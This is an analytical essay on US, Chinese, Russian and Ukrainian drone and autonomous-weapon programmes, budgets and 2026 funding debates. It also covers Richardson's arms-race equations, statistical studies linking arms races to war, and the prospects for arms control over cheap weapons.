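Replicator apparently delivered hundreds of drones, though the exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), the programme's former director said it was on track when he left a few months before the deadline. Supporters say its more important result was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. The purchases that followed are a better test, because a change in buying habits is hard to measure.

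### Catching up in small drones

Congress paid for the next purchases through the reconciliation law of July 2025, which set aside $2.5 billion for small drones. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some tax and spending measures by a simple majority. The money comes on top of the annual defence budget, usually as a single sum.

Officials explained the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026. Owen West, the Pentagon's adviser on the programme, said the aim was to arm American troops with "lethal drone technology that has proliferated across the world" (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). West was citing proliferation as a reason to buy a weapon, but he was talking about equipping soldiers with a technology that others already had.

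The United States had no lead in low-end weapons to defend. Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, told the hearing that American industry and the Pentagon were both "years behind the curve". He said that China had captured more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones, and that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones.

The programme's manager, Travis Metz, said the Pentagon had committed $1.1 billion over 18 months and would start by ordering 30,000 small attack drones. Ukraine makes that many FPV drones in less than two days. Metz said the first goal was to expand American supply chains so that prices fall, and the second was to supply drones to the armed forces.

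### The request for $54.6 billion

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). That is about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received for fiscal 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

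Only $1 billion of the drone plan's funding was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a new reconciliation bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation gives the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

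The published totals overlap, so adding them counts some money twice. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against them. Their $74.6 billion total already includes the $53.6 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work a year earlier, so the combined request is now about four and a half times as large.

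The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the reconciliation money for drones as follows.

| Use | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems and signalling steady demand to industry | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | $4.5 billion |
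| Training people and units to use them | $4.3 billion |

The money in the fourth row, about 8% of the total, comes closest to funding a lead in autonomy. Most of the rest would pay for more drones, the means to supply and operate them, and defences. That is sensible if production is the main problem, but it looks more like an effort to catch up than to develop something new.

In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy and use drones. The command does not yet exist; it needs legislation, and its target date is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In June, a Senate committee had already proposed a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems,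 led by a four-star officer (Breaking Defense, 2026).

On 14 October Hegseth said that the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to raise its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. He may have been repeating the April request for $53.6 billion, all of which the Pentagon's documents also put in reconciliation, but Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats the two requests as separate.

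### What Congress has done with it

The Pentagon can use the money it requests only after Congress enacts a bill providing it. The Pentagon then "obligates" the money by signing contracts, and pays the companies later. By mid-November Congress had not enacted the fiscal 2027 defence spending bill, so none of the requested $54.6 billion was available.

The House Appropriations Committee offered DAWG $1 billion and gave $1.4 billion to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the work on stopping small drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft on 16 November that would give both more. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force. If that $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would receive about 7% of what the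 Pentagon wanted.

The rest depends on a reconciliation bill that few people expect. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller bill to cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran might still be possible.

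The senators object more to how the drones would be funded than to the drones themselves. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argue that companies will not build factories based on a one-time payment. They also complain that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. That figure covers all the defence money in the law, not just drone funding, but it suggests that the Pentagon would have had trouble using another $53.6 billion quickly.

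### China

Chinese official texts present AI as the next stage of war between advanced armed forces. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority, and warned that China risked technological surprise and a widening generational gap in weapons. In 2022 Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

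Chinese military writers use "intelligentised" warfare to mean fighting in which AI connects sensors, commanders and unmanned weapons so that one side can decide faster than the other. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, which uses data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's military network and strike them. The intended opponent is the United States rather than a militia, which would have no such network to attack.

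At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed jets, large underwater drones, and lasers and microwave weapons for use against drones. The parade is weak evidence of whether these systems work or how many China has, because the organisers chose what to show. China does not publish how many military drones it makes or how much it spends on them. Researchers at CSET studied 343 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old and based on public records, which leave out secret purchases.

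China's largest advantage is its civilian drone industry, which it could presumably turn to military use faster than the United States could build a comparable one. But nobody outside China knows how quickly it could do this, or how well commercial drones would work under heavy jamming.

Within its borders, China relies on controlling who may fly drones. National rules in force since January 2024 require owners to register their drones under their real names and restrict where they can fly them. These rules also help the government watch its citizens, but they protect people from cheap drones without requiring a lead in weapons.

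### Russia and Ukraine

In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. The war in Ukraine has since shaped Russian programmes much more than any such ambition. Russia's defence ministry created Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics and sends its own units to the front. Major General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG, described Rubicon to the senators in March as a new command structure built outside conventional doctrine to hunt valuable targets. Russia has also set up a separate branch for unmanned forces, which one of its officers said in November 2025 already existed.

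Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and that this was not enough. Outsiders cannot verify the figure, and most of the drones must be small. It is also uncertain how autonomous they are. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can use AI to search for and select targets. Ukraine is Russia's enemy, and the wreckage it examined can show what equipment a drone carried but not how often it attacked without human approval.

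Russia must also protect its own population from cheap weapons, since Ukrainian drones regularly reach refineries and other targets deep inside the country. Its responses have included placing air-defence guns and missiles around important sites, closing airports and cutting mobile internet service, which some drones use for guidance. Russia mass-produces attack drones but still has no reliable way to stop them, which is evidence against the idea that a country that masters a weapon will learn how to defend against it.

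Ukraine is the best case for that idea. It builds large numbers of attack drones, and its engineers and soldiers used what they knew to develop the cheap interceptors that now protect its cities. But Ukraine innovated because it had too few missiles and was fighting Russia, a major power and a much larger country, not because it set out to stay ahead. It created a separate unmanned branch in 2024, two years into the full-scale invasion.

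### What the American money is meant to protect

Governments give three kinds of official reasons for these programmes: rivalry with another major power, protection of forces and protection of the home population. A single programme can serve all three, so the budget cannot be divided exactly among them, but the largest relevant items in the American request for fiscal 2027 give a fair idea of the proportions.

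| Item | Request | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | Strengthening the armed forces and their suppliers |
| AI computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Lasting "strategic advantage" |
| Defences against unmanned systems | $20.6 billion | Protecting bases, personnel and important sites |
| Golden Dome | $17.9 billion | Protecting the country from missiles and other air attacks |

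Rivalry with other states is the easiest motive to find. Replicator was a response to China, and the Pentagon's budget book lists deterring China as one of its main priorities. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies its bill by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and does not include any armed group in that list.

Protecting forces became a more prominent concern after the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Senator Jack Reed told the March hearing that Iranian attacks, including some by drones, had caused American casualties. Asked about the April request, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's drone-on-drone fighting "to protect our force". This resembles the argument for staying ahead, except that it concerns protecting soldiers rather than civilians.

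The 2026 National Defense Strategy makes defending the homeland the Pentagon's first line of effort, but protecting the home population is not the main purpose of its drone spending. Golden Dome, the centrepiece of homeland defence, is mainly meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles, which armed groups cannot build in makeshift workshops. Another $2.3 billion budgeted for homeland defence initiatives pays for operations on the Mexican border, National Guard deployments in Washington and a Guard reaction force. The budget book also covers drug cartels, the armed groups closest to American towns, but not their drones.

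If the United States fears that cheap weapons will be used against it at home, its counter-drone funding is therefore the most likely place to find evidence of that. The task force's duties include protecting American airspace, and the Department of War wants $14.4 billion partly to extend protection to more than 250 sites. The request does not show how many of these sites are in the United States or how many people live near them.

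$14.4 billion spread evenly over 250 sites would be about $58 million each. At that price, protecting all of the more than 19,000 cities and towns in the United States would cost over $1 trillion. The estimate is crude because some of the money is for mobile defences and a small town needs less protection than an air base, but it helps explain why governments start with bases and power stations.

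Civilian agencies have spent less. The 2025 reconciliation law also gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency $500 million for grants to help state and local governments detect and stop drones, starting with the places that would host the 2026 football World Cup. The same law set aside five times as much for the military to buy small drones.

European governments have been more explicit about the danger drones pose at home. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and other drones, which nobody has publicly traced, closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours. The European Commission then proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, a network of sensors and interceptors that it wants fully working by the end of 2027. Germany's federal police formed a drone defence unit that December, with roughly €100 million for equipment over two years.

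These programmes aim to protect civilians from cheap weapons, but European officials mostly fear Russia rather than independent armed groups. The programmes buy radars, jammers and interceptors and draw heavily on Ukrainian experience, and they don't depend on inventing the weapon first. The Commission's plan began with protecting airports and borders, but it also includes drones for striking targets on the ground.

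### Whether "staying ahead" is the real reason

Officials may talk about staying ahead because it helps them win support for programmes they want for other reasons, and there is good evidence for this. The Department of War requests $500 million for AI projects to "stay ahead of our adversaries", and the work includes automating intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. Some of this work may be useful, but officials could use the same phrase to justify almost any programme.

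Industrial interests also play a clear part. Metz put supply chains before soldiers, and the largest part of the drone request is partly a signal to manufacturers. Companies that would benefit also help to shape policy. When Hegseth announced the new command, he set up Project Meridian to study the future of war and chose Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril as two of its directors. An Anduril executive had earlier told Robertson that he hoped Replicator would grow to "real scale" under Hicks's successors.

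Yet officials can profit from a real threat, or help others profit from it. Drones have killed a great many soldiers in Ukraine, and a country that cannot make motors and batteries has a military problem as well as an economic one. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would have to decide how many "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones. The Pentagon has so far said only that it might make such cuts. If it does cut costly aircraft or missiles to pay for drones, against the wishes of the companies and members of Congress that support them, the sceptic's explanation will look much weaker.

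That would show that the Pentagon sincerely wants the drones, but not that it wants them to protect civilians. Orders for millions of attack drones make sense for a war with China, which American officials have been preparing for since before small drones became a serious threat. The two aims may be inseparable, because engineers who build attack drones learn how to stop them. The office that Hegseth created in July gives this some support, since it puts offensive and defensive systems under one manager. But a government that mainly feared cheap weapons in the hands of armed groups would not need millions of attack drones to study them.

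Rivalry between major powers therefore explains most of what the United States and China are building, and the war in Ukraine explains most of what Russia is building. Industrial interest helps to explain why Washington insists on buying American even at many times the Chinese price. Governments have responded to the fear of cheap weapons being used at home mostly with jammers, interceptors, registration rules and police units. If militias and cartels gave up their drones, the Pentagon could drop some of its counter-drone work, but nearly all of its stated reasons for the $54.0 billion would remain.

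## What the argument predicts about arms races

A government that thinks it can protect its people only by staying ahead will not be satisfied with matching its rivals. Two governments that both think this way cannot both succeed. Once several countries follow this argument, each will keep building in response to the others. How far they go depends on how strongly each one reacts and how much the building costs.

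### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist best known for his work on weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their role in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries, measured for example in billions of dollars a year. Then

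yearly change in *x* = *k* × *y* − *α* × *x* + *g*

yearly change in *y* = *l* × *x* − *β* × *y* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *α* and *β* measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The last terms, *g* and *h*, are grievances, meaning reasons to arm that would remain even if the other side had no weapons. A country's term is negative if it feels goodwill toward the other.

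A set of university lecture notes, *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, works out the result. Arms settle at a fixed level if

*α* × *β* > *k* × *l*

so the two burdens, multiplied together, must outweigh the two reactions. The first country then settles at (*βg* + *kh*) / (*αβ* − *kl*), and the second at (*lg* + *αh*) / (*αβ* − *kl*). If the reactions outweigh the burdens and both sides have grievances, arms grow faster and faster.

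Suppose two identical countries each start at 20, with a burden of 0.5 and a grievance of 10. If each has a reaction of 0.3, both settle at 10 / (0.5 − 0.3) = 50, but if each has a reaction of 0.6, they never settle.

| Years from the start | Arms of each country, reaction 0.3 | Arms of each country, reaction 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 39 | 98 |
| 10 | 46 | 226 |
| 20 | 49 | 787 |

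A small change in the equations represents the wish to stay ahead. Suppose each country wants *r* times as many arms as its rival, and each year closes a fraction *K* of the gap between what it has and what it wants:

yearly change in *x* = *K* × (*r* × *y* − *x*) − *α* × *x*

Two identical countries then race without limit if *r* is greater than 1 + *α* / *K*. With *K* at 0.5 and the burden *α* at 0.1, the threshold is 1.2. If both want to be 10% ahead, the burden stops the race. If both want to be 30% ahead, both grow their arms by 5% a year forever, and neither gets the lead it wants. When *r* is 1, each side only wants to match the other, and arms levels always settle. Richardson studied that case and thought it could not be a complete account, because arms races do happen.

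Richardson tested the original equations on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. For each extra £1 million of combined spending, the total grew about £0.73 million a year faster, as the equations predict for a runaway arms race. Richardson estimated that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million of spending, so their 1909 budgets were just above the level at which a race begins.

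The fit is very good, but it uses only four points. Smith adds that the same curve would appear if each country's spending grew because of its own arms industry, or if both countries were responding to a third. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Later researchers fitted the equations to many pairs of countries and found little evidence of a steady relationship. India and Pakistan looked like a good example from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

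### Adding a threat from armed groups

The third party might be armed groups with cheap weapons. To include them, add a threat *m* to both equations:

yearly change in *x* = *k* × *y* − *α* × *x* + *g* + *m*

Suppose two identical countries have no grievance against each other, and each has a burden of 0.5 and faces a threat of 4 from armed groups. Without the threat, both could disarm completely and stay disarmed. The threat leads both to arm, and how much they arm depends on whether each also reacts to the weapons the other bought against the armed groups.

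| Share of the other's arms that each country reacts to | Reaction *k* | Level at which both settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| Half | 0.15 | 11 |
| All | 0.3 | 20 |

In the bottom row, armed groups by themselves account for only 8 of the 20. The other 12 comes from two countries reacting to each other's precautions, even though they have no quarrel.

A fixed threat raises the level of arms at which both sides of a stable rivalry settle, but it cannot turn that rivalry into a runaway one, because the threat does not appear in the stability condition. If the reactions already outweigh the burdens, however, even a tiny threat is enough to start an arms race between two friendly, disarmed countries.

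The result changes if the powers' own weapons leak to armed groups, as Roff expected in 2015. If the threat grows by 0.05 for every unit of arms that either power holds, both countries in the bottom row settle at 40 instead of 20. If it grows by 0.1 or more, they never settle. The two countries then race without any grievance, because each round of building leaks more weapons to the groups they both fear.

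### Attack, defence and telling them apart

How strongly a country reacts to its neighbour's weapons depends on what those weapons can do. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Robert Jervis proposed two variables: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a state's defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

| | Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | They look different |
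|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | The most dangerous case, since a state can protect itself only by threatening others | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but an aggressor may still win |
| Defence has the advantage | States alarm each other, but each can become fairly safe | The safest case, since states can buy protection that threatens nobody |

Jervis split the first variable into two questions. Does a state have to spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack? With the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first or to wait?

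Drones favour defence in some settings and attack in others. In the air, Ukraine's $1,000 interceptors cost far less than the one-way attack drones they stop, which favours defence, but jet-powered drones and large salvos still get through. On the ground, drones have helped defenders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that neither side in Ukraine can gather troops for an assault without the other's drones detecting them. At sea, by contrast, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

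Jervis was thinking mainly about taking territory. Cheap drones seem to make that harder but make it easier to hurt people and destroy expensive equipment far behind the front, so a country might be safer from invasion but less safe from bombardment. Drones also seem to give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because aircraft parked in the open are easy targets, as Ukraine showed when it attacked Russian air bases in 2025.

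It is also hard to tell an offensive swarm from a defensive one. A fixed jammer is fairly clearly for defence, as is a short-range interceptor that can barely carry a warhead. But the same swarm of reusable armed drones could guard a base or attack one, and outsiders cannot see the software that determines which. Simpson calls a swarm's choice of target "a matter of detail". Even a purely defensive weapon can help an attacker. Jervis's example was Egypt's air-defence missiles in 1973, which protected the Egyptian troops who crossed the Suez Canal to attack Israeli forces.

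Large swarms could therefore fall into the most dangerous box of the table, especially if they also favour the attacker. Jammers, guns and small interceptors are closer to the safest box. If a government uses jammers and interceptors to protect its towns from armed groups, its neighbours have little to react to, so *k* stays low. But if only a swarm can stop a swarm, *k* is high, and defending against armed groups feeds a race between states. So far, most working defences are of the less threatening kind.

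### The 2015 forecast after eleven years

The 2015 open letter contains more specific predictions. It does not cover remotely piloted drones, so the table has separate scores for autonomous weapons and for cheap armed drones in general.

| Prediction | Autonomous weapons | Cheap armed drones of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| A race among major powers | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Cheap mass production | Partly borne out | Borne out |
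| Use by armed groups | Not borne out | Borne out |
| Sale on the black market | Not borne out | Partly borne out |
| Selective killing of groups | Not borne out | Partly borne out |

The race gets a middling mark because the major powers are plainly competing, but much of their spending has other causes.

The number of autonomous weapon designs has grown, but the weapons made by the million are still drones whose pilots choose the targets. Until about 2015, the main weapon that could circle an area and pick its own target was Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 24 such models in 16 countries, though they vary in how much they do without a person.

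Armed groups such as the Houthis and the Mexican cartels also use those drones, but no well-documented case exists of such a group using a weapon that picked its own victims. The illegal trade likewise consists of parts and simpler drones. Russia gets AI processors from grey-market suppliers, but no black-market sale of a finished autonomous weapon is publicly known.

The signatories associated selective killing with warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the Turkish Kargu-2, a small drone used in Libya, can identify people by their faces, and that at least 14 other models have specifications suggesting they could hunt individuals. They also say that makers and governments are often vague about whether anyone has used such weapons without human oversight. Human pilots have meanwhile done something similar. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry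 found that Russian drone crews had hunted civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and called the killings crimes against humanity. The victims lived within range of the drones, and a pilot chose each one on a screen.

The Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* estimates that tiny autonomous drones could cost $100 each. If half of them miss and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, or $400 per death. The paper also suggests that drones able to pick out an ethnic group or a uniform might weaken the moral qualms that hold some killers back. The cost estimate is for a weapon that nobody is known to have built, and an ordinary FPV drone with a guidance module already costs about $700.

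The signatories gave few dates, so predictions that have failed so far may still come true. They correctly said that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, but they were less accurate about the order of events. They expected the major powers to race first and cheap weapons to follow. The cheap drones came first, from hobby shops, Iran and a war in which Ukraine had too few missiles, and the largest American budget requests came afterwards. An agreement between the major powers in 2015 might have slowed autonomous targeting, but it probably would not have prevented the drones that armed groups fly today.

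### Whether to call it an arms race

Many people already call the competition over AI weapons an arms race. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* reports that the Dutch non-profit PAX saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race", and the Future of Life Institute's article describes the race in autonomous weapons as a literal arms race.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, disagreed that military competition in AI is an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending by at least two comparable countries, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic pressures. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research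 and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also pointed out that AI is a general technology like electricity, so most of the race to adopt it has nothing to do with weapons. He preferred to call the military competition a security dilemma.

He made a similar point to Rodriguez in 2025, when he said AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition". He thinks the winner of a military revolution is usually whoever works out how best to use a new technology, not whoever gets it first.

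Six months later the Pentagon requested $74.6 billion for drones and defences against them, about four and a half times its previous request. That is about 5% of a total request of roughly $1.5 trillion, which would have been an increase of more than 40%. The drone figure isn't directly comparable with Scharre's, because it includes many weapons with little or no AI. But if spending is the test, a request this large is abnormal.

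Scharre's numbers are out of date, but the American request alone does not prove him wrong. Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race concerns money that governments spend, and Congress has not provided most of what the Pentagon wanted. The definition also requires at least two countries. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% each year from 2023 to 2025, which is fast but below Wallace's threshold, and nobody outside China knows how much of it goes to AI weapons.

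A looser definition, which only requires each side to respond to the other, fits better, since American and Chinese officials have each cited the other country's strength as a reason to build weapons. But these are the reasons they gave in public, and both countries would surely have bought some of the same weapons anyway.

Scharre also worries that talk of a race can bring one about. Governments that think they are racing may field weapons before testing them properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 Americans in April 2000. The developers were under pressure from schedules and funding, not from a rival, so a belief in a race would add to a problem that militaries already have. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that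 military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

The pressure to let machines decide as fast as a rival's do may count as an arms race even when military budgets are modest. Scharre compares it to the way predators and prey evolve together, each getting faster without gaining on the other. Stock markets have crashed suddenly when trading programs reacted to one another in milliseconds. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading automatically, but two armies have no regulator to stop them.

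### Whether arms races lead to war

The statistical argument began in 1979, when Michael Wallace published a study of 99 disputes in which arms races seemed to lead to war almost every time. Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, presents Wallace's results alongside those of two later researchers, Paul Diehl and Susan Sample, and adds a new test.

| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
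|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Michael Wallace never published his measure of an arms race, and others could not reproduce it. He also split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of his cases of war. Diehl's corrected figures still show a small gap in the same direction, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about three times in ten.

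A gap as large as Sample's would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand if arming and war were unconnected. Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* found a link with every measure of arming and list of disputes it tested, and still found it after removing the disputed pairs from the world wars. Miller's much larger dataset covers confrontations between strategic rivals and counts those that killed at least 1,000 people as wars. Miller warns that his measure of a build-up is unfinished, but the last two rows agree closely. A dispute that follows an arms race is about three times as likely to become a war as one that doesn't, though roughly three-quarters or more of the disputes that follow arms races do not become wars. In Miller's data, 90% of wars had no mutual build-up before them.

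None of this proves that arms races cause wars. States arm when they expect to fight, so hostility may cause both the arms race and the war. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 100 are bitter and 900 are mild. Bitter disputes become wars 30% of the time and mild ones 6% of the time, whether or not anyone arms. But 60% of the bitter disputes follow an arms race, against 4% of the mild ones. About 20 of the 96 disputes with an arms race then become wars, as do about 64 of the 904 without one. These rates, 21% and 7%, are almost exactly what Miller found, although arming has no effect in this example.

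A sample made up only of disputes also leaves out any case in which a build-up deterred a rival so well that no dispute began. This would make arms races look more dangerous than they are.

Most of this evidence also comes from an age when each side could count the other's ships, guns and soldiers. Scharre told Rodriguez that software is much harder to compare, because two countries can hardly find out whose swarm is better without fighting. Each may then overestimate its chances. But AI may also help states see an attack coming, as satellite images did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Scharre thinks the overall effect could go either way.

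### From smaller wars to a race between major powers

An arms race between major powers may also start from wars they aren't fighting against each other. Kempkey and colleagues describe a pathway in which smaller wars speed up the development and spread of AI weapons, and major powers that see those weapons work then race to acquire them. That race might make a war between the major powers more likely.

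According to the argument, the first step is close to certain. Fighting in Ukraine has cut development times from years to months, and one Ukrainian system that scans drone video was already flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. Allies also share lessons. North Korea agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Shahed-type drones, and Iran has applied lessons from the Shahed's use in Ukraine to weapons that it later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

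The second step is much less certain, and Kempkey and colleagues call it "genuinely open". A race could lead to war if both sides believed that AI favours the attacker, since each would be afraid to wait. A race could also leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by Rider, Findley and Diehl, which found that arms races are most dangerous between established rivals, as the United States and China certainly are.

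However, they note that drones in Ukraine have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, so other armies may conclude that defence is stronger. They also accept that Scharre may be right about the label, and that countries might be modernising in parallel for their own reasons. In Richardson's terms, a distant war would then act like the threat from armed groups, leading both countries to build up arms at the same time without reacting to each other.

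They therefore conclude cautiously that the race is likely to intensify, but that any increase in the risk of war between major powers is uncertain and "possibly modest". When they call an effect likely, they mean that the risk probably goes up, though perhaps only slightly. They did not estimate the initial risk of such a war. Most of their evidence comes from Ukraine, which counts as a smaller war only because their definition includes any conflict without major powers on both sides. Russia is one of the countries whose arms they are trying to explain, and it is building drones mainly because it is using them. The American and Chinese programmes would be a better test, but both countries were already planning for AI warfare against each other before Russia's full-scale invasion.

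## What limits could be agreed when the weapons are cheap

Rival powers have sometimes slowed an arms race by agreeing on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with long-range missiles in 1972. Those negotiators did not have to worry about militias building such missiles. Simpson doubted that a ban on low-end weapons could hold, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, not a cartel that buys motors, cameras and explosives. A major power might therefore keep its agreements with rivals and still think it had to stay ahead of groups outside those agreements.

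### What state restraint can still achieve

Armed groups get much of what they have from states, as the Houthis got the Shahed from Iran. Armies also slowly improve a weapon in battle, losing thousands of drones to jamming and changing the design each time. A group that copies the latest version gets these improvements without the losses. If states stopped making, exporting and refining a type of weapon, and stopped teaching others to use it, armed groups could probably still build something like it, but later, in smaller numbers and with more failures.

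Anti-personnel landmines are a fair test of whether limits on cheap weapons can work, because they cost a few dollars and almost anyone can improvise one. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans them. The ban cut off much of the supply from factories. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has nearly vanished. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between the late 1990s and 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. Homemade mines, mostly laid by armed groups, are still being produced, and in several recent years they hurt more people than factory-made ones.

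Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of armed groups to sign a pledge against anti-personnel mines. A group that hopes to govern a country has some reason to sign, but a cartel has much less, and a group whose aim is to kill civilians has none.

### Four kinds of limit

States could limit high-end systems, for example by capping the number of uncrewed combat jets. Armed groups cannot build these, so it hardly matters that they stay outside the agreement. Few countries can make such aircraft, and satellites can see them on runways. But the major powers badly want these jets, which makes a limit harder to agree on.

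Limits on use let states keep the weapons but restrict what commanders may do with them. A state might promise that a person will approve every attack, or that a weapon will search only a small area for a short time. States can easily make such promises in peacetime and drop them once a war starts, so each side has a reason to keep developing the technology in case the other breaks its word.

A narrower ban could cover autonomous weapons that attack people. The ICRC has asked for one since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict. The CCW's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people is an encouraging precedent. The United States, Russia and China all joined it, and armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs. But a blinding laser differs physically from a rangefinder, whereas a drone that recognises trucks may need only new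 software to recognise people.

Supply controls restrict who can buy drones, parts, explosives and software. They are the only limits aimed directly at armed groups, and they don't need the groups' consent.

### Inspection and military secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states so often build weapons when they could save money by agreeing not to. They argue that a state will accept limits only if it can see enough of its rival's forces to catch cheating, but seeing more also helps it learn how to defeat those forces. Agreement is therefore possible only if some level of openness would reveal cheating without endangering the state under inspection, and often no such level exists.

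After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq also learned about the country's security forces and important sites. That information could help the United States bomb them, and Saddam Hussein's government kept obstructing the inspectors. The missile agreement of 1972 was easier to reach because satellites could count silos without revealing how to destroy the missiles inside, so the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of launchers.

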